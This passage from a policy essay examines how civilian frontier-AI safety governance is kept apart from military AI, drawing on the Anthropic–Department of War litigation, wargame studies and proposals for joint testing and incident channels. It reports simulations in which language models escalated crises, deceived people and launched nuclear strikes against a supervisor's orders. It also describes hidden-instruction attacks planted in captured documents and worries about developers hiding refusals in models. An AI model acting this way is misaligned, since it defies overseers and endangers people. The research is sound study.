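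The methods section limits the findings to civilian governance, but the abstract does not mention this exclusion. The abstract reports that 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and someone who reads nothing else may assume that this figure covers armies. It also reports that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. A binding defence procurement rule that required such tests would not have been counted, so this finding does not show whether such a rule exists.

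The researchers did not compare rules for military AI, but they did use military strength when they checked their choice of jurisdictions. It was one of six equally weighted factors in a score meant to show that the sample covered a wide range of countries.

Each of these exclusions is defensible on its own, but together they can mislead policymakers. A minister who asks for the best evidence on frontier models may receive reports with detailed findings on schools, banks and power companies and almost none on armed forces. The minister could easily mistake the lack of research on military problems for evidence that those problems are small.

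Good reasons for an omission also apply more strongly to some kinds of evidence than to others. Secrecy makes it hard to count a defence ministry's internal rules, but researchers can still compare the policies that ministries publish and the positions that governments take in public talks. Bruun and colleagues could cover military and civilian AI in separate parts of one chapter, working mostly from public documents, because diplomacy leaves a public record. People outside a ministry may never see the tests it ran on a model before giving it to its intelligence officers.

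## What goes unexamined when the subjects are separate

A 2026 lawsuit revealed part of how the US Department of Defense checks a frontier model before its staff use it. Anthropic, an American developer, sued the department over a dispute about limits on the military use of its model Claude. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which uses the department's newer name, the Department of War.

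Claude is a convenient model to follow from training to military use. Anthropic sells one version to the public and has supplied another, Claude Gov, to American national security agencies since March 2025. Lin's order describes the safeguards on both.

### From training to a commander's screen

The table shows who checks a model like Claude at each step. The last two rows describe the American case.

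| Step | Who checks what | Under which commitment | Do the results reach the next user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer checks whether the model follows people's intentions | Mainly its own policy | Very little |
| Developer's risk tests | The developer looks for dangerous abilities and loss of control | The Seoul commitments; the EU AI Act for models sold in the EU | In part, through published reports |
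| Government testing | An AI safety or security institute looks for similar risks | Voluntary agreements, as at Bletchley | The developer sees them; the public sees some |
| Public release | The developer watches for harmful use | Its usage policy | Only what it chooses to report |
| Sale to the defence department | Cloud companies and the department test security and behaviour | Contracts and the department's own rules | Yes, inside the department |
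| Use in decision support | Commanders and military lawyers judge the particular use | International humanitarian law; the Political Declaration | Rarely outside the department |

A defence ministry can read a developer's published test results before buying a model. The results may show that the model writes good malware or sometimes hides its mistakes, which are both useful to know. They are unlikely to show how often it omits an important detail when summarising thirty patrol reports, because the Seoul commitments do not include testing for that.

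Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, the American department and outside cloud companies test its security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with those of people and with baselines for the model. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback but does not run or supervise the evaluation.

This is the right kind of test for the officer with the patrol reports, provided that somebody has decided beforehand what a good summary must mention. Some of the prompts would also need to be long bundles of reports, because short, tidy documents would not reveal the problem.

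Once the model is in use, its developer learns very little. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the monitor cannot stop or change an answer. On the public version, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. If officers discover that the model tends to ignore the last few reports in a bundle, Anthropic will find out only if the department tells it. A hospital that uses a closely related model to summarise patients' notes may never learn of the problem.

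Findings about the commercial version of a model may not apply to the version a government agency uses. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. An outsider who had tested only the commercial version would have had a poor idea of what the agency used afterwards.

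### What the British and American institutes test

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also said the institute would assess frontier AI together with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence.

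In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It asked the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might endanger national security, naming cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also asked the centre to assess foreign models and develop evaluation methods with other agencies, including the Department of Defense.

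Both governments thus brought defence officials closer to the testing of frontier models than the Bletchley papers had, but the tests were still meant to show whether a model could help someone attack the country. Neither announcement gave an institute the task of checking whether a model was good enough for the country's own intelligence officers. The institutes' published remits include testing models for misuse and related security risks, but not testing them for military use. The institutes may do some of that work privately, and the word "unclassified" in the American remit suggests that other agencies handle the classified part.

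Some results from civilian tests would still be useful to an army. Testers often try to make a model ignore its instructions, because a criminal might do the same. An enemy could try it too, by leaving behind a document with a hidden instruction for whatever software later summarises it. If an army knew how easily such tricks worked on the model in civilian tests, it would have a reason to keep captured documents away from it, or at least to have a person read them as well.

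### Reliability in military tasks

Critics of the present arrangement say that nobody outside the armed forces checks whether AI works reliably in war. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) makes this case about systems that use modern AI to target or apply force, including software that only advises a commander. It argues that no binding standards govern how countries design, validate or deploy these systems, and that armies still certify them with procedures meant for conventional machines.

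One danger they describe is brittleness, a rapid drop in performance when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training. Testing can make this worse. An army might train a system on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment could improve its performance in Europe but worsen it in the tropics, and no one would notice until the army was sent there.

The example is hypothetical, and most of the real systems on the list are drones, ships and vehicles. The list does include two language models, Defense Llama from the American company Scale AI and ChatBIT from the Chinese army, both as demonstrations.

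Fujimoto and Benz (2026) work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, but wrote *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* in their own names. They argue that present safety methods cannot guarantee that frontier models will behave reliably in military settings, where states also react to one another. Ordinary testing misses these reactions because a developer usually studies one model with one user. In a crisis, two governments might each consult a model, and each model's advice would change the situation that the other had to assess.

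#### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have studied how language models behave when they play states. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but no model chose to give way or withdraw, even under acute pressure. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating.

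In the simulation, the conflict also sped up when both models found each other's threats credible. This should worry anyone who relies on deterrence, because in theory a state whose threats are believable will be attacked less.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), published in August, extends this kind of evaluation from escalation to the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations in 2025 with twelve models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1. According to Fujimoto and Benz, some models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Models with better reasoning did not avoid these failures. The disobedience matters only if someone has connected the model to weapons it can launch. It is still arguably the most relevant result for an army, because a commander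 can correct bad advice but not an action that a system has already taken against orders.

Much of this work follows a design that Rivera and colleagues used in 2024. They told five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, to act as national decision-makers, and used another model to simulate the consequences of their choices. Over 14 simulated days, the five models chose from 27 options that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Some games began peacefully, while others started with an invasion or a cyber-attack. All five models escalated at first by a statistically significant amount. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose a very violent action, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when.

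*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) is less pessimistic. It reports that two simple changes requiring no technical skill substantially reduced escalation in a game of this kind. It also describes another experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States. If the results depend this much on the model, the role and the instructions, an army cannot apply one headline figure from a game to its own software and would have to test its own set-up.

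#### What the games can show

The games have other limits. The researchers tell the model that it is playing the part of a president, and its training data probably includes many novels and war-game reports in which the crisis gets worse. The researchers also decide which options to offer, and when a list of 27 includes nuclear attack, some player will eventually pick it.

Without human players for comparison, it's also hard to say how much escalation is too much. People escalate in war games too, so a model that does so may be imitating them closely. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The people and the models behaved broadly alike but differed significantly in particular actions.

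The experiments used models available to civilians, some of them small or a few years old. Claude Gov has different safeguards and could behave differently. The games also do not cover the officer's actual task. A model that plays a calm president may still leave the school out of the summary, and one that plays a reckless president may summarise perfectly. The experiments are good evidence that politeness to customers does not guarantee caution in a crisis, but poor evidence about most of the work that armies currently want from language models.

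#### The armed forces' own checks

Defenders of the separation reply that armed forces test what they buy and have lawyers review new weapons. The court record supports the claim about testing, at least in the United States. Military testers can also use classified reports and real operational plans, which outsiders will never see, so their results could well be more relevant than a civilian institute's.

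The defence department relied on its tests selectively. In March 2026 Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a memo warning that AI models were highly vulnerable to manipulation and that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. Lin found that the department's record did not discuss its ability to test each Claude model before use, or why such tests would fail to reveal drift or hidden biases. Good tests should have eased some of Michael's worries. If the department's tests cannot detect these problems, it would presumably benefit from having outsiders examine the models too.

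The other defence, that a joint forum might have produced no agreement, is weak here because a government does not need China's consent to have its own institute test a model on summaries of military reports. Secrecy and a shortage of staff better explain why an institute might not do this work. The case for outside testing is therefore fairly strong, but it mostly counts against how governments divide the work at home, and only partly against how they divided the summits.

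### Military competition

A second complaint is about what the summits discussed. If armed forces compete for better AI, governments may rush developers, buy models sooner and accept fewer safeguards. A summit on frontier AI safety that never mentioned this competition would omit one cause of the danger.

The argument works only if countries are reacting to one another's military AI and those reactions speed up the development of frontier models.

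Simmons-Edler and colleagues assert that uncertainty about AI weapons has already fuelled an arms race and prompted major investment. They add that policymakers who do not know how much the weapons will matter may overestimate them out of caution. This is plausible, but their list of systems from nine countries shows only that many armed forces are investing. Ukraine, for example, has an obvious reason to build drones that is unrelated to what India is building. To show a race, they would need evidence that one government raised its spending or relaxed its tests because of what another had done, and they do not measure this.

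The evidence that military demand speeds up frontier models is weaker still. In July 2025 the US defence department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. In November 2026 the company was worth almost $2 trillion after its first day on the stock market, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The agreement's full value is about 0.01 per cent of that. Contract payments and market value are different things, but the comparison suggests that investors were not relying mainly on Pentagon contracts.

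Fujimoto and Benz draw a related contrast between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas competing private companies are driving AI. A summit meant to slow the race between developers would have to deal mainly with commercial competition, whether or not military officials attended.

Military rivalry may slow some developers down. Governments already restrict exports of AI hardware, such as advanced chips, to delay rivals' models, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect similar limits on software. But these restrictions could also persuade a rival to spend more on making its own chips, so their effect on the overall pace of development is hard to determine.

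There is better evidence that military demand affects safeguards. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". A developer that wanted American military business would then have to accept every lawful use, including any it thought its model handled badly. The order is not much evidence about the speed of training, but it is a documented case of a military buyer asking developers to remove limits.

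Cybersecurity is another case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive work. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair weaknesses in software. According to press reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which gathers signals intelligence, began deploying Mythos. A government whose agencies want such a model has a reason to welcome the next version even while it worries about misuse.

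Defenders of the separation can argue that a joint forum could not have done anything about this, and their case is much stronger here than it was for testing. Any useful agreement would have to include the United States and China, and neither endorsed the A Coruña principles, which were far less demanding than a limit on military AI would be.

Verification would be a further obstacle. Fujimoto and Benz recall that the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from the outside, but only the SS-20 was banned under a 1987 treaty with the United States. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable test for a language model. An inspector given the weights of a model that summarises reports could not tell from them whether the reports came from a bank or an air force, and an army could install different weights the next day.

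Discussing military AI at the summits probably would not have produced an agreement to limit military competition, because governments would have been unlikely to accept limits they could not verify. It might have helped establish how much that competition contributes to haste. At present, people who call it a main cause and people who leave it out of the discussion are both relying largely on judgement.

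### A dispute over a contract

The third complaint is that governments have left limits on the military use of frontier models to private contracts. The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department is an example.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for the defence department permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model.

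In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March.

#### What each side wanted

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also worried about its reliability in surveillance, since it might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but he added that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

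The department held that the law and the president, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said that at a December meeting the company's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during an operation. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

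The department was reasonably concerned that a commander needs to know beforehand what a tool will do, and that voters cannot remove a software company's board if it makes a bad decision about a war. Anthropic's reliability argument was also reasonable, since an engine maker can tell an air force not to fly above a certain height without claiming a veto over the war. That comparison fits Anthropic's argument about surveillance law less well, because that argument concerns what a government should be allowed to do even if the model works perfectly.

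#### The designation and the courts

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

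Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as defence up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing that they were "very close".

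Because the department had relied on two statutes, Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. The courts reached different results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation while the case continued |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Ruled one designation unlawful and found retaliation for the company's speech |
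| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

In California, Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. She relied partly on undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

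In April the Washington court said it was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the second statute did not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised.

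Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is open about its limits and enforces them does not pose a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction matters for anyone who sells software to an army, because the buyer can go elsewhere only if the supplier announces its limits before the sale.

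The two rulings also emphasise different technical facts. Lin stressed that installed models do not change and that the department tests each new one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the Washington majority gave more weight to Anthropic's control over training and to the possibility that it could supply updates. It notes that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Both courts therefore had to consider how far a developer could hide a refusal in a model and whether a buyer's tests would find it. Frontier safety researchers study very similar questions under the heading of loss of control.

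The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in department work. It does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

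#### What a contract leaves open

A limit in one company's contract does not restrict the armed forces if they can buy a similar model from someone else. OpenAI, a rival developer, announced its own agreement with the department around the time the department broke with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. The public had no independent assessment of either company's terms.

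No one outside Anthropic and the department settled the factual question of whether Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic relied on its own training and testing, and the department had separate evaluations. An independent result could have helped whichever side was right, but it would not have settled their disagreement about surveillance or about who should decide.

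Defenders of the separation can point out that a contract allowing "all lawful uses" is still limited by law. Humanitarian law applies to an American strike whatever the contract permits, and the Pentagon has its directive on autonomous weapons. A joint summit declaration would probably not have changed the outcome. The American government declined to endorse even the non-binding A Coruña principles while it was negotiating with Anthropic, and a declaration would not have determined how the judges interpreted an American procurement statute.

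That answer works better for weapons than for surveillance. Humanitarian law barely covers a government's surveillance of its own citizens in peacetime, and the military track is mostly about armed conflict. The summit track could treat surveillance as a civilian matter, but the user would be a defence department. Lawmakers could set a limit that applied to every supplier, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) already discussed the dispute as a potential issue for Congress in April.

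Outsiders also have trouble finding out what a contract forbids. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. By the end, according to Lin's order, the company insisted on only two limits, neither of them that broad. Michael may have been describing earlier terms or his own reading of the later ones. Without the lawsuit, the public would have had little more than the two sides' statements to rely on.

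## Proposals to join, link or further divide the two subjects

Governments could deal with these gaps in five ways. They could put military use on the agenda of the AI summits, or keep the meetings separate but share testing methods and incident reports. They could connect the two subjects through the UN, or leave the most dangerous issues to the United States and China. Or they could separate civilian and military AI more strictly.

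Most of these proposals exist only in outline, so a practical example makes them easier to compare. Suppose governments wanted to agree on how to evaluate a general-purpose model that helps an army's staff plan operations. This would require the participation of the right states, experts on AI models and experts on military planning, as well as information about how such models fail in use.

### Military use on the summits' agenda

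Defense Priorities made the clearest call for a joint agenda in June 2024, the month after the Seoul summit. Bree Megivern, a contributing fellow there, argued that governments' wider AI safety efforts would be ineffective without meaningful steps to regulate military AI. She called on the United States and the other signatories of the Bletchley Declaration to agree on plans for regulating military uses, so the same governments would take part, presumably with some defence officials added. A more modest version would be a single session on the frontier models that armies buy, which is close to what Baroness Hodgson had asked for in the House of Lords.

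Seven months later, just before the Paris summit, 30 researchers considered how wide the summits' agenda should be. Their policy memo from Oxford University's AI governance initiative, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), drew partly on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. The group included Yoshua Bengio and several researchers from Chinese institutes, who did not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

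They compared three agendas: the governance of advanced AI alone, advanced AI plus its benefits, and advanced AI plus other topics such as misinformation. They recommended that the summits keep advanced AI at the core, because no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems. They warned that a wider agenda would bring many more technology companies into the summits and draw them into disputes such as how to regulate social media.

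None of the three agendas is about military use, so the memo does not answer Megivern directly, and its reasoning could support either side. Velasco and colleagues define advanced AI by what a system can do, not who uses it, so a frontier model that plans operations for an army would belong to their core subject. Lavender, the Israeli program that was Megivern's main example, probably would not. A session on frontier models in armed forces would fit their recommendation, but a session on military AI in general would be the kind of widening they warn against.

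The memo also proposes that a core group decide on the governance of advanced AI, while a broader set of countries discusses how AI can serve the public. The core group would consist of the European Union and fifteen countries, including the United States, China, India and Britain, with the leading AI companies as members or observers. This group would be well suited to testing models but less suited to finding out how armies use them, because it leaves out Ukraine, Israel and Russia, which have all used AI in recent wars.

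The main difficulty with adding military AI to the summits is that technology ministers cannot speak for their armed forces. A host that also invited defence ministries would have to deal with their secrecy and disputes, and would duplicate much of what REAIM already does. It might also lose the support of India, which has joined every AI summit text but none of the main declarations on military AI. Velasco and colleagues recommend neutral venues to keep the major powers involved. By that standard, Switzerland, the 2027 host, is about as good a place to try this as any likely host.

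### Separate forums with shared tests and incident reports

Governments could leave the meetings as they are and exchange only what both sides need. Technology ministries and AI safety institutes would share methods for testing models, and defence ministries would share their experience of using them. The two sides might agree on a common way to describe a test, covering the task, the number of attempts, who marked the answers and what counted as a failure. They might also report certain failures to each other.

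The reports need not reveal much. An army could warn civilian users that a model overlooks part of a long bundle of documents, and leave out the operation, the country and what the documents said.

Researchers can already look up civilian AI incidents, such as those in banks and schools, but few armies offer similar records. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) uses data from an OECD monitor in which recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of that increase probably reflects better recording and wider use of AI.

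SIPRI has come fairly close to this approach. On 9 and 10 September 2026 it held a closed meeting in Stockholm on how states and companies can work together on lawful military AI. According to SIPRI (2026), the participants included defence and foreign ministries, companies, academics, NATO, the Red Cross and the UN's disarmament research institute. They compared how states and companies deal with each other, and how far they consider humanitarian law, when they design and buy military AI. SIPRI plans to turn the work into recommendations on norms, standards and guidance for industry. This usefully connects armies with their suppliers, but it does not connect the military meetings with the AI summits.

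Velasco and colleagues suggest that the AI safety summits align their schedule with other forums, share information with them, and hold smaller technical meetings between the annual summits. They had the UN and the network of AI safety institutes in mind, but the same arrangements would work for REAIM. The Nairobi summit on military AI comes shortly before the Geneva AI summit in 2027, so officials could take a draft test from Nairobi to Geneva without changing either agenda.

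#### AI researchers and arms control

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control, not just an advisory one, working with diplomats and military leaders. They define arms control for AI as diplomatic agreements that limit the military applications most dangerous to public safety, deterrence and the balance of power.

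Their argument depends on verification, a problem that diplomats cannot solve by negotiating. Inspectors once used neutron measurements on Soviet missiles, but they have no equivalent for AI. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. In the meantime, they point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk by making rivals more open with each other, without requiring them to accept limits. Shared tests would be one such measure.

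Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want AI researchers to take part in discussions of the rules. They say defence officials led the early work with little scientific input, and that some of the resulting definitions were of little use. One influential definition covered only weapons that could expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which left out nearly everything armies had. They propose extra oversight for any system that both depends on modern AI methods that bring particular risks, such as failing in unfamiliar conditions, and contributes to decisions about lethal force with some degree of autonomy, even if a person supervises it.

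A model that proposes targets for an attack could meet both conditions. A model that summarises patrol reports is harder to classify, because it may influence a decision to use force without recommending anything. But the test is at least based on a system's function rather than its maker's label.

There is a strong case for putting researchers in charge of the technical work but a weaker one for letting them lead the diplomacy, since they can know how a model fails without knowing what a commander needs or what a rival government will accept.

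In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a much larger institution, an International AI Agency modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectors. It would grow out of the AI summits and the network of safety institutes, starting with joint evaluations and moving on to agreed safeguards, monitoring and inspections of data centres. States that stayed outside could lose access to the most advanced chips.

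Such an agency could be good at detecting the secret training of a frontier model, which takes a huge number of chips. It would be less good at detecting a model that an army uses to help plan wars, because an army can adapt and run a finished model on far less equipment.

All kinds of sharing face a simpler obstacle because an army that reports a weakness in its model shows its enemies what to exploit. It could wait until it had fixed the fault, or report only faults that also affect civilian users, but a cautious defence ministry would probably still send very little. Civilian testers could easily end up supplying most of the information while armies mostly read it.

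### The UN route

States could connect the two subjects at the UN by widening the scientific panel's mandate, which excludes military matters. They could also create a regular link between the Global Dialogue on civilian AI and the talks on military AI.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also led the World Internet Conference's 2026 report, want a global system for AI safety centred on the UN. They say governance has fragmented as countries pursue different priorities. Their argument is about AI in general, but it applies well to a UN that runs separate processes for the same model depending on who uses it.

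With a wider mandate, the panel could assess the published evidence on models in military planning, and every UN member would receive its assessment. The General Assembly would first have to renegotiate the sentence that limits the mandate, which governments tightened over several drafts. Some states may have accepted the panel only because of that sentence, so the panel's supporters could lose more than they gained.

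Linking the talks would be easier. The First Committee adopted a resolution on 30 October 2026 that provides for structured dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028, according to SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026). States have not yet agreed what they want from these dialogues and are due to discuss it there. The organisers could invite a panel member to explain civilian evidence, for instance on how often language models invent facts. The panel would stay within its mandate, and the diplomats could work out what the findings meant for their armies.

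American opposition is the biggest problem for either plan. The United States has already turned away from the UN's talks on military AI. President Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The UN could hold useful talks without the Americans, but it would be discussing the evaluation of frontier models without the government that has jurisdiction over many of their developers.

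Size is another drawback. Velasco and colleagues warn that universal membership would make it harder for a summit to stay focused and reach agreement. Writing a test requires deciding details such as how many errors are too many, and nearly two hundred delegations are unlikely to settle those in a few days.

### A direct channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. At that meeting, the American side proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI-related national security incidents, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

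The American statement after the summit announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese statement mentioned continuing the dialogue, preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

#### Whether it covers military systems

The two governments' published wording neither includes nor excludes military systems. The phrase "national security incidents" in the American proposal could cover an accident involving an army's AI. However, the governments also agreed at the same summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports as a separate item. That suggests they expected soldiers to discuss military emergencies elsewhere.

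The experts whom the broadcaster Voice of America consulted for *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly have civilian accidents in mind. The consultant Paul Triolo gives the example of an AI agent that gets into websites in the other country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution mentions an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also includes deliberate attacks that use AI, and says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both countries' leaders quickly.

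A military system could therefore come up in the channel if an AI agent had damaged it or if it had caused an accident. None of the three experts describes the channel as a place to discuss how armies choose, test or use their models.

#### What has happened since September

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that the Chinese and US armed forces held a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and talks on safety at sea in Shanghai later that month. Its account of the two meetings does not mention AI.

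In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the AI dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported the speech on 11 November but gave no date for a formal session.

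Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, has the fullest account of his remarks.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this agreement in a written statement after the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally on both countries to make sure AI always remains under human control. So far, the main evidence for the military part of the agreement is what an American minister said on television.

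Bessent's two formulas also differ. A rule that humans must take part in any military decision would bar an air-defence system from firing at an incoming missile by itself, while a rule covering only major actions would allow it. "Involved" might mean that an officer designed the plan or only clicked to approve it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

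#### What a channel could do

War on the Rocks describes the September agreement as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, since it restrains neither country and has no means of enforcement. Its Cold War examples show that such measures can still be worthwhile. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it to avoid misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they added centres for reducing nuclear risk, which began to cover cyber incidents in 2013. A channel that begins with runaway AI agents could later cover military systems too, though this could also take decades.

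These measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement, the Vienna Document.

War on the Rocks also mentions an episode from spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, when an AI system produced a false intelligence report that almost brought the United States and China to war. If that is right, the danger came from office work that few people would call a major military action. A hotline might help leaders correct such a mistake in time, but it would not show why the model produced the report or why someone believed it.

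Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. The two governments could write some together without disclosing anything about their own systems, and they might discover that they were worried about different things.

Other countries would have no say in this, although their armies will use the same models and a war would affect them too. The talks also depend on good relations between the United States and China, which may not last. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the rapprochement as fragile, with another meeting due in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security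 Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve.

### A firmer boundary

Some researchers have reason to want less contact between civilian and military AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list dangers to their profession. A university laboratory that takes military money may have to follow secrecy rules that stop it publishing or working with foreigners. Defence programmes may recruit civilian scientists without telling them clearly what the work is for or giving them a way to refuse. Governments may also restrict publications and researchers' travel, because civilian discoveries are easy to turn to military use.

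A firmer boundary between military and civilian research could protect researchers from some of this. Universities, research funders and defence ministries would agree to keep military projects in separate laboratories, with their own staff, funding and secrecy rules. They could require anyone who moved a project from one side to the other to tell the people working on it. Arms-control diplomats would not need to take part, and any country could begin without another's consent.

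The boundary would do more to protect laboratories from military takeover than to control how armies use models. An army can read a published paper or buy a model from a company without taking over the laboratory that produced it. Strict separation might leave armies with the same models but fewer people who understand the models' faults.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not want that outcome, and they ask AI researchers to engage more with the armed forces on policy. A scientist can refuse to work on a weapon and still tell a defence ministry that its test is poor, provided the ministry lets the scientist see the test.

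### Companies in the room

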